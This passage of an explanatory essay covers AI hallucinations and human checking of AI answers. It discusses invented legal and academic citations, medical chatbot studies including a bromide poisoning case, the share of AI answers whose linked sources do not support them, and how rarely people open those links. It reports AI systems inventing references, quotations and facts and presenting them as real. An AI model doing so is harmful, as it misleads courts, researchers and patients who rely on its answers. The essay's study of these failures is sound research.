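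Lawyers have meanwhile been using AI more. Brinsa describes Stanford research on civil complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. In Santa Clara County, California, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI help rose from about 5 percent in 2024 to about a third in 2026. These estimates are sensitive to the detection program's settings. On one sample, changing a single setting raised the share flagged from about 10 percent to about 98 percent, so the researchers calibrated their method on documented hallucination cases. If the trend is right, errors are falling while the number of documents written with AI help is growing, so each of these documents is a good deal less likely to contain an error than before.

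A larger share of the errors may also now go unnoticed. A clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to see that a brief misdescribes it. If better models invent fewer cases but still misstate what some real ones decided, a larger share of the remaining errors will be missing from the database.

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar collection for the United Kingdom. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) recalls that in February 2025 he knew of only two or three British cases and expected the technology to solve the problem. By October 2026, he had 100 entries. He provisionally attributes 64 to people or companies without a lawyer or to lawyers representing themselves, and 18 to lawyers acting for others. The remaining 18 were mixed or unclear.

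These figures don't show that people without lawyers make more mistakes per document, because nobody knows how many documents each group wrote with AI. Lee also warns that his collection includes suspected and disputed cases, and that an entry does not prove anyone used AI. People made citation errors long before chatbots existed, and *R v J* may be a case of human error.

### References to papers that nobody wrote

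A reference in an academic paper tells readers where to find the evidence, and most readers assume that the source exists. In November 2025, news outlets reported that more than half of ChatGPT's references were invented or contained errors. The figure came from *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models*, by Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025).

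Researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write six literature reviews. For each of three mental disorders, it wrote one general review and one on digital treatments. The researchers looked for all 176 references in academic databases. They could not find 35 (20 percent) and classified these as fabricated. Another 64 were real but had errors, most often in the DOI, a code that leads to a paper's web page. The remaining 77 (44 percent) were real and correct.

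The share of fabricated references depended strongly on the disorder.

| Disorder | Fabricated references |
|---|---|
| Major depression | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 29% |

Depression has by far the largest literature of the three. A narrower subject also led to more fabricated references, at least for binge eating disorder, where the rate was 46 percent in the specialized review and 17 percent in the general one. Kalai and colleagues' argument about one-off facts predicts this pattern.

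With only one review for each combination of disorder and subject, the exact percentages could easily have come out differently. The model is also old, and many current chatbots search the web before they give references. But the direction of the result matters to newcomers, because the model gives worse references on obscure subjects, where they need more help. They could probably have found the main papers on a well-known subject without it.

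Most of these errors would do little harm to someone using the references as leads. If the title is real but the DOI is wrong, a search for the title finds the paper. Even an invented title can be useful, because a model usually makes it up from words in real titles. HyDE searches with an invented passage for the same reason. A student could search for the main words of an invented title about online therapy for binge eating and find real papers on the subject. The harm comes from copying the reference into a bibliography, where readers take it to mean that someone has established a fact when perhaps nobody has.

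### Reports, libraries and conferences

The consulting firm Deloitte put such references into a report on the welfare system for the Australian government, which had paid about A$440,000 for it. In August 2025, Chris Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book she had not written. It also cited other works that did not exist and quoted a judge using words that were not in the ruling. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used GPT-4o.

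The correction resembled the one in Delaware. Rudge observed that Deloitte had replaced single invented references with several real ones but kept the claims they were cited for. He concluded that the claims had never been based on any particular evidence. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings. The new references may well support those findings, but finding sources for a conclusion already written is a poor way to test it, because the person searching has little reason to look for papers that disagree.

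Rudge recognized the error because he knew his colleague's work. A newcomer would have had to look up each reference. Librarians increasingly do this checking for other people. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia estimated that about 15 percent of the reference questions her library received by email came from ChatGPT, Scientific American reported in December 2025. Some of them asked for books, articles or historical documents that had never existed.

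An invented historical document is harder to rule out than an invented article. An article citation gives a volume and page number, so a librarian can open the volume and see that something else is on the page. A letter may exist in a single copy, in a box that nobody has cataloged in detail, so the librarian can search for hours without proving that it isn't there. The person who asked may then suspect the library of hiding it. Asking a librarian whether a letter exists is a sensible way to check a lead, but a model can produce leads in almost no time, and each one may take up a librarian's afternoon. Monperrus made the same complaint about reviewing scientific papers.

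Invented references also get past expert reviewers. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported scanning 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It found at least 100 invented references across 51 of them, about 1 percent. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can look up the references it listed.

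The NeurIPS organizers replied that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. This is fair, because a paper can report a sound experiment and still cite a nonexistent article in its introduction. But readers who use references to learn about a field will look for the article and find nothing, or take the reference as proof that somebody has already answered a question. Each copy of an invented reference also makes it look more genuine to the next person who searches for it.

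### A diagnosis to ask a doctor about

Medicine offers good examples of people using a model's answer as a lead. In 2023, the American news program *Today* reported on Alex, a boy who had been in pain for three years. He had seen 17 doctors, and none had found a cause that explained all his symptoms. His mother, Courtney, typed everything she knew into ChatGPT, including his MRI notes, which she entered line by line, and the fact that he would not sit cross-legged.

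ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue attached to the spinal cord restricts its movement. Courtney found a group of families of children with this condition, and their stories sounded like Alex's. She made an appointment with a neurosurgeon, who looked at the scans and confirmed the diagnosis. Alex had an operation.

If the suggestion had been wrong, the neurosurgeon would presumably have said so, and the family would have spent time and money on one more appointment. ChatGPT therefore did not have to be reliable for this to work. The story doesn't show how often such suggestions are right, because families seldom appear on television when a doctor rules out the chatbot's idea.

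### Bromide instead of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), describes a 60-year-old man who had no such appointment. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He told his doctors that after consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced table salt for three months with sodium bromide he bought online.

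He then came to a hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day, his paranoia had worsened and he was seeing and hearing things that were not there. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. The doctors diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was fairly common in the early twentieth century, when many sedatives contained bromide. He recovered after three weeks in the hospital.

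Eichenberger and colleagues could not see his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody knows exactly what answer he got. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

The answer was true as chemistry, since bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning. The mistake was probably in the man's question, as it is when the homeowner asks which mold killer works best on salt deposits. A newer model would be more likely to ask what the substitute was for, but the man might also have misread a good answer.

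"Sodium bromide" would have been harmless if the man had treated it as a lead to check, because a search for the name with "toxicity" or "side effects" brings up descriptions of bromism. He did look for it outside the chatbot, since he had to buy it, but finding a shop that sells a substance confirms only that it exists. Nothing he found stopped him. He also had no quick way to notice the error over the next three months, because bromide builds up in the body gradually and poisoning can impair the judgment a person needs to recognize it.

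### What happens when the public asks

These two cases are unusual. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led study in *Nature Medicine*, measured how well ordinary people do with a chatbot's medical help. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right answers.

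The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which for many people was a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
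| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people using a model did no better than the fourth group on either measure, even though the models could almost always identify a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, the models named a relevant condition in only about two thirds of the conversations. When they missed it, the participants had often left out important symptoms. A model that received the whole scenario had all the details, but a person has to decide which ones to mention. Many participants also left the right condition out of their final answer even though the model had suggested it.

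We can apply the earlier formula for half-remembered films, where a search succeeds with probability $c \times r$. The chance $c$ that the model offers a right name was about 0.67, and participants named a relevant condition about a third of the time. The chance $r$ that a person picks the right name out of the conversation was therefore only about 0.5. This estimate ignores participants who thought of the condition themselves, so the true value may be lower. Unlike someone who has forgotten a film's title, a person without medical training has no memory to help them choose between gallstones and indigestion.

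Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants given the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, described the symptoms in similar terms. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to get emergency care.

Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did considerably better than real people, and their results poorly predicted how real people would do. Developers who test a medical chatbot on simulated patients may therefore overestimate it. A model playing a patient probably gives a fuller and more orderly account of the symptoms than a worried person who doesn't know which ones matter.

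The study is limited because its participants were not ill, and a person in real pain might ask more questions or describe the symptoms better. It also used models from 2024. Newer models know more medicine and are more likely to ask about missing symptoms, which could raise $c$ substantially. But the 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases when given all the facts, so more medical knowledge alone could not have helped much. Newer models would have to be better at getting information from people and at presenting the most likely explanation clearly.

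A test of a newer product suggests that models can still struggle to judge what level of care a patient needs. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai examined a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for health questions that January. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses.

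ChatGPT Health recognized classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it recommended less than emergency care in 52 percent of its responses to cases that doctors considered emergencies. For example, it advised some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within one or two days. In borderline cases, it was also more likely to recommend less urgent care when a relative had played down the symptoms.

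The researchers wrote the cases and included many borderline ones, so the 52 percent figure does not mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all real emergencies. They also tested the chatbot without patients, so the results do not include the errors that Bean and colleagues found in real conversations. OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

In both studies, the models had more trouble advising people what to do than doctors would want, and people are most likely to act directly on that part of the answer. They can take a list of possible conditions to a doctor, as Courtney did with her suggestion. If a chatbot wrongly sends someone to a doctor, they lose an afternoon, and the doctor can correct the mistake. But if it wrongly advises them to stay at home, they may not see anyone who could correct it until their symptoms get worse.

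## Linked sources, and whether people open them

A chatbot that searches the web can in principle find out that a case like *R v J* doesn't exist before citing it. It looks for pages on the question, writes an answer from them, and adds links so that the reader can check the answer. But the links help only if the pages support the answer, and the reader has to open them to find out. Tests have found many links that don't support the answer, and few people seem to open them.

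### One question, many searches

Google's *Introducing AI Mode in Australia* explains that AI Mode, a form of Google Search that replies in prose, breaks a question into subtopics and sends out many queries. Google calls this method query fan-out. According to Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode*, Google also uses it in Deep Search and some AI Overviews. Robby Stein, a Google vice president, gave the example of someone who wants things to do in Nashville with a group, for whom the model may search for restaurants, bars and activities for children.

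If the homeowner asks about the white fuzz, a chatbot might work like this:

1. A language model writes several queries, such as "white deposit on basement brick" and "efflorescence or mold".
2. A search engine returns pages for each query, and a program passes parts of them to the model.
3. The model writes more queries if something is still missing, such as "seal brick after efflorescence".
4. It writes an answer from the pages and puts links after some of the sentences.

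The homeowner no longer needs to know the masonry terms. Google reports that early testers typed questions nearly three times as long as ordinary searches, so people seem to describe their problems more fully. Several queries can also cover several possible causes, which a newcomer might not think to check.

However, the homeowner also sees less of the search. The answer may mention efflorescence but leave out the names the model rejected. Someone searching by hand would have compared photographs of efflorescence and mold with the wall. Unless the homeowner uploads a picture, the chatbot can only compare pages with a short description of the wall. If the model searches as though the fuzz were mold, all the links may lead to accurate pages about mold, and opening them won't reveal the mistake.

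### Do the linked pages support the answer?

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers. These included links to pages that did not support the claim and answers with no source at all.

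| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |

Gemini raised the overall figures a good deal. The other three assistants averaged about 34 percent for any significant problem and 18 percent for sourcing problems.

When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news. Its link for the segment led to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information in the answer. A reader who opened the link would have seen that the video didn't support the answer, but not that the segment was satire.

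A claim with a bad link can still be true. Only 20 percent of the answers had a significant accuracy problem, so at least 11 percent had a significant sourcing problem but no significant accuracy problem. A reader who doesn't find the claim on the linked page still has to check it elsewhere.

The test may have made sourcing harder than usual, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. That could have encouraged the assistants to credit the broadcaster with things it had not published. The reviewers also worked for organizations with a stake in how AI companies use their journalism. But the request can't explain everything, since all four assistants received it and their results still differed widely.

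The assistants were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in an earlier round to 37 percent. The assistants also declined to answer less often, 0.5 percent of the time instead of 3 percent, so some of the errors were on questions they might previously have refused. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures, which describe the free assistants of mid-2025. Today's probably do better.

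Lawyers can use tools that search legal databases instead of the open web. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to three such tools. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated about 17 percent of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research about 33 percent. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated 43 percent of the time.

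One question was why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that legalized same-sex marriage across the United States. She actually joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI searched a good database, but it did not correct this mistake and added more false information about the case.

LexisNexis, which makes Lexis+ AI, had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The claim can be true in the narrow sense that every link leads to a real case, even if the case does not contain the rule attributed to it, as with *Perconti*.

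### Answers drawn from the user's own documents

People can also give a chatbot a set of documents and ask questions about them. The chatbot then doesn't have to find good pages, so most of the remaining errors come from how it reads and reports the documents.

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents) on 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok. They asked each tool the same five questions, ranging from broad to very specific, with 10, 100 and 300 documents, though ChatGPT accepted at most 100. Of the 40 answers, 12 (30 percent) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM.

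With so few answers, the difference between the tools could be chance. NotebookLM gave 15 of the 40 answers and 2 of the 12 bad ones. If the 12 bad answers had fallen among the tools at random, NotebookLM would have had two or fewer of them with probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \frac{\binom{15}{k}\binom{25}{12-k}}{\binom{40}{12}} \approx 0.07 .$$

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The answers also came from the same five questions, and only one person checked them for errors. Hagar and colleagues present the results as a guide to the kinds of errors journalists will encounter, not as precise error rates.

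The tools seldom invented names or numbers. More often, they presented a senator's opinion as fact, or stated who a document was written for when the document gave no indication. ChatGPT described a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim the cited source did not make. That source was a real document on the right subject, so a reader who opened it would have had to read with some care to notice that the claim was missing.

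*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports a much larger test, covering 35 open models. A program generated a database of made-up facts and produced documents from it, so Roig knew exactly what the documents contained. Some questions were about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, or about details that a particular document lacked. The correct response was to say the information was missing, and Roig counted any invented answer as a fabrication.

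The table shows the lowest fabrication rate that some of the models achieved at three document lengths. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so 32,000 tokens are roughly 24,000 words and 200,000 tokens are about the length of a long book.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
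| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |

The typical model made up an answer to about a quarter of these questions even with the shortest documents. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that Roig tested made up answers to at least 10 percent of the questions, though GLM 4.5, the best at shorter lengths, was not among the 11.

These rates apply only to questions that the documents don't answer. If one question in twenty is like this, a model that makes up an answer to 25 percent of them will do so for $0.05 \times 0.25 = 1.25$ percent of all questions. Newcomers probably ask more such questions than specialists do, because they don't know what a document is likely to contain. For example, someone could upload a report on efflorescence and ask what it recommends for a type of brick it never mentions.

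Models that were good at finding facts could still invent them. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90 percent of the questions about a single document correctly, but it fabricated an answer 53 percent of the time when the documents didn't contain one. A user who tests a tool with questions whose answers are in the documents may therefore overestimate its reliability. Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, did not test any of the closed models behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so the figures don't describe those products.

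### How often people open the links

For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1 percent of visits to search pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. They also stopped browsing more often after a page with a summary (26 percent) than after a page without one (16 percent).

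Google tends to show summaries for certain searches, such as full questions, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference. But the 1 percent figure doesn't depend on that comparison. If anything, it overstates how often people used these links to check the summary, because some who clicked probably just wanted to read more.

The self-reported figure is higher. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The two results are compatible because a person who opens a link under one answer in fifty can truthfully say that they click through. People may also remember themselves as more careful than they were.

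People can often reasonably leave the links closed, because many errors matter too little to justify the time spent looking for them. But people may also leave them closed when the answer matters, because they trust it too much. In BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35.

Links can add to this trust without anyone opening them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Reeves's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026) describes a survey with a similar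 result. A familiar name under an answer is good evidence only if the answer reports that source correctly, and in the EBU's test the answers often did not.

### What makes people doubt an answer

People can't easily tell which answers are most likely to be wrong and therefore most worth checking. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) had models answer multiple-choice and trivia questions and explain their answers. Participants read the explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

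A standard way to measure such estimates is to sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert ,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers are in group $b$, $a_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $c_b$ is the average confidence in them. Suppose readers are 90 percent sure of 60 answers, 70 percent of which are right, and 60 percent sure of another 40, half of which are right. The calibration error is then $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.16$.

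Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers. The models' internal confidence was better calibrated than people's judgments and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the explanations did not convey it. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at spotting errors. This is a reason to be wary of expert roles, which tend to make answers longer.

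When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved. Most chatbots don't display the numbers behind this confidence, so their users can't make the same change. Asking a chatbot how sure it is only produces more text, which may not reflect those numbers.

The wording of a doubt matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which might have been due to chance.

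A general warning that AI makes mistakes does not identify which answers are wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three remedies, including such a disclaimer, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, an experiment with 400 people. The remedies reduced how often people accepted bad advice, but generally did not improve their ability to tell good advice from bad. People who become more suspicious of everything also reject correct answers. Labels on AI material may have the same weakness. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that on average 24 percent of people surveyed in nine countries had seen such a label in the past week.

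Sources were more helpful in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, but they relied less on wrong answers when the system also provided sources. This seems to conflict with the finding that even random citations increase trust. A likely reason is that sources help people who use them but mislead people who only notice that they are there. People in an experiment about judging answers may also open more links than the Google users in Pew's data.

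### Ten scientists and their own papers

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts do better, using questions about the experts' own work. They recruited ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three papers they had written and wrote twelve questions about them. A program found relevant sentences in the papers, and a language model wrote answers with citations.

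The scientists first read the answers and talked through any faults they noticed. They then reread the answers with a list of questions about particular types of error, which the researchers had developed from 68 earlier answers. The table shows how many scientists identified some of these errors at each stage.

| Error | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
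| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Invented or misdefined a term | 1 | 0 |
| Invented a number or measurement | 1 | 0 |
| Invented a page, section or table number | 1 | 2 |
| Invented details of a citation | 1 | 8 |

Only one scientist noticed an invented citation detail without help, and did so because the error was in their own name. With the list, eight people found such errors according to the paper's table, but its text names only five, so eight may be too high, though either figure is a large increase.

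All ten scientists noticed when an answer misunderstood their work, so they were reading carefully. They were concentrating on the science and probably took the references for granted. For a newcomer, the references may be the most important part of the answer, because they lead to the rest of the field.

The scientists always used the list on their second reading, so they might have found some of the errors without it. But they found no more invented terms or numbers on that reading, though the list covered these too, which makes it more likely that the question about citations helped. With that question, the scientists knew where to look and could compare the citation with their own paper. A longer list may not help with errors that require more thought.

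The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model from 2023. Current models make far fewer errors of this sort, so the experiment is better evidence about readers than about current chatbots. Readers who see fewer errors would also get less practice at noticing them.

Checking the links would not have revealed some of the errors. One scientist asked how diffractive optics, which bend light with fine surface patterns, are made, but the answer described their properties and uses. The scientist commented that "none of it's wrong", but it did not answer the question. A newcomer who opened the sources would have found support for every sentence, and might not have noticed that the answer didn't explain how the optics are made.

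### A check that the lawyer thought had happened

The lawyer who wrongly thought that her tool had checked her citations was defending the insurer State Farm in a Los Angeles lawsuit. A homeowner had sued over delays in repairing her house after a 2020 fire. In August 2026, the homeowner's lawyers told the court that they could not find cases State Farm had cited. LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reports that State Farm's lawyers then admitted that AI had produced them.

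According to Brinsa, one of State Farm's lawyers reviewed the filings and found seven nonexistent cases across eight of them, as well as wrong case names and invented quotations. She said she had used Irys, a program built for legal work. She had mistakenly believed that it checked citations internally and was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a database American lawyers have relied on for decades.

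Irys's current documentation describes separate functions for searching case law and for verifying citations, the latter called Cite Check. The case law comes from CourtListener, a free database, and the company advertises that users don't need Westlaw. Brinsa points out that the documentation doesn't show which version the lawyer used or what appeared on her screen. But it does show how easily someone could use such a program to write text and assume that it had also checked the citations.

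The judge later ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* explains that this was one cent below the amount at which California law requires a notice to the State Bar, which licenses and disciplines lawyers.

A supervising lawyer in New York described a similar belief. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* covers the case, a lawsuit against an architectural firm over an alleged house collapse. A junior lawyer had apparently used AI to write an argument and had not taken the time to check it. Her supervisor believed their firm had recently acquired a version of Westlaw with AI. In both cases, people relied on the name of a trusted database instead of checking the work.

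A program can do part of the checking. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* presents a test set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, into which researchers put five kinds of false citation. A program can detect nonexistent cases and mismatched names by looking them up in a database, but it needs the text of the court's decision to detect the other three kinds. A tool that advertises "citation checking" may therefore do only the database lookup, and a user has to find out which errors it looks for. One simple test is to give it a false citation.

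### Do fewer errors make people check less?

The legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, and the BBC's figures improved within months. This suggests that chatbots that search make fewer mistakes than those that answer from memory, and that they are getting better. But if people respond by checking less, they may lose part of the benefit.

How much they can lose depends on how often they checked before. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $k$ the share that people check, and $d$, as before, the chance that a check catches an error. If people check right and wrong answers equally often, the share of answers with an uncaught error is

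$$e\,(1 - k\,d).$$

People who switch to a better tool and stop checking altogether are still better off if the new tool's error rate is more than a fraction $kd$ lower than the old one's. In the table, a check is assumed to catch 90 percent of errors.

| Share of answers checked before | Fall in errors needed to make up for no longer checking |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 22.5% |
| 100% | 90% |

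Someone who hardly ever opens a link gains from almost any improvement in the tool, even if they stop checking altogether, because they checked so little before. The BBC's figures fell from 51 to 37 percent, a reduction of about 27 percent. If errors fell that much, a person who used to check a quarter of the answers could safely stop. A lawyer who used to read every case could safely stop only if the tool made a tenth as many errors.

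Some evidence suggests that people do become less careful with better AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of different quality for assessing job applications. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications, followed its recommendations more automatically, and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. This was one experiment on hiring, and the recruiters had a lot of their own knowledge to contribute. Newcomers have less to contribute, so they lose less by following a good tool.

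People who keep checking may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants look for tools among other objects in pictures. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. The number of missed tools still fell from about 3.5 to 0.3 per hundred pictures, because there were far fewer tools to find. If readers of AI answers behave the same way, better AI tools will leave fewer uncaught errors overall, but checking will catch a smaller share of the errors that the AI still makes.

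The formula also leaves out what people do with the answers. After ten good replies about paint and damp, the homeowner may ask about removing part of a load-bearing wall. Even if the tool is seldom wrong, it would be worth opening at least the link behind that answer to check whether the page gives the same advice for this kind of wall.
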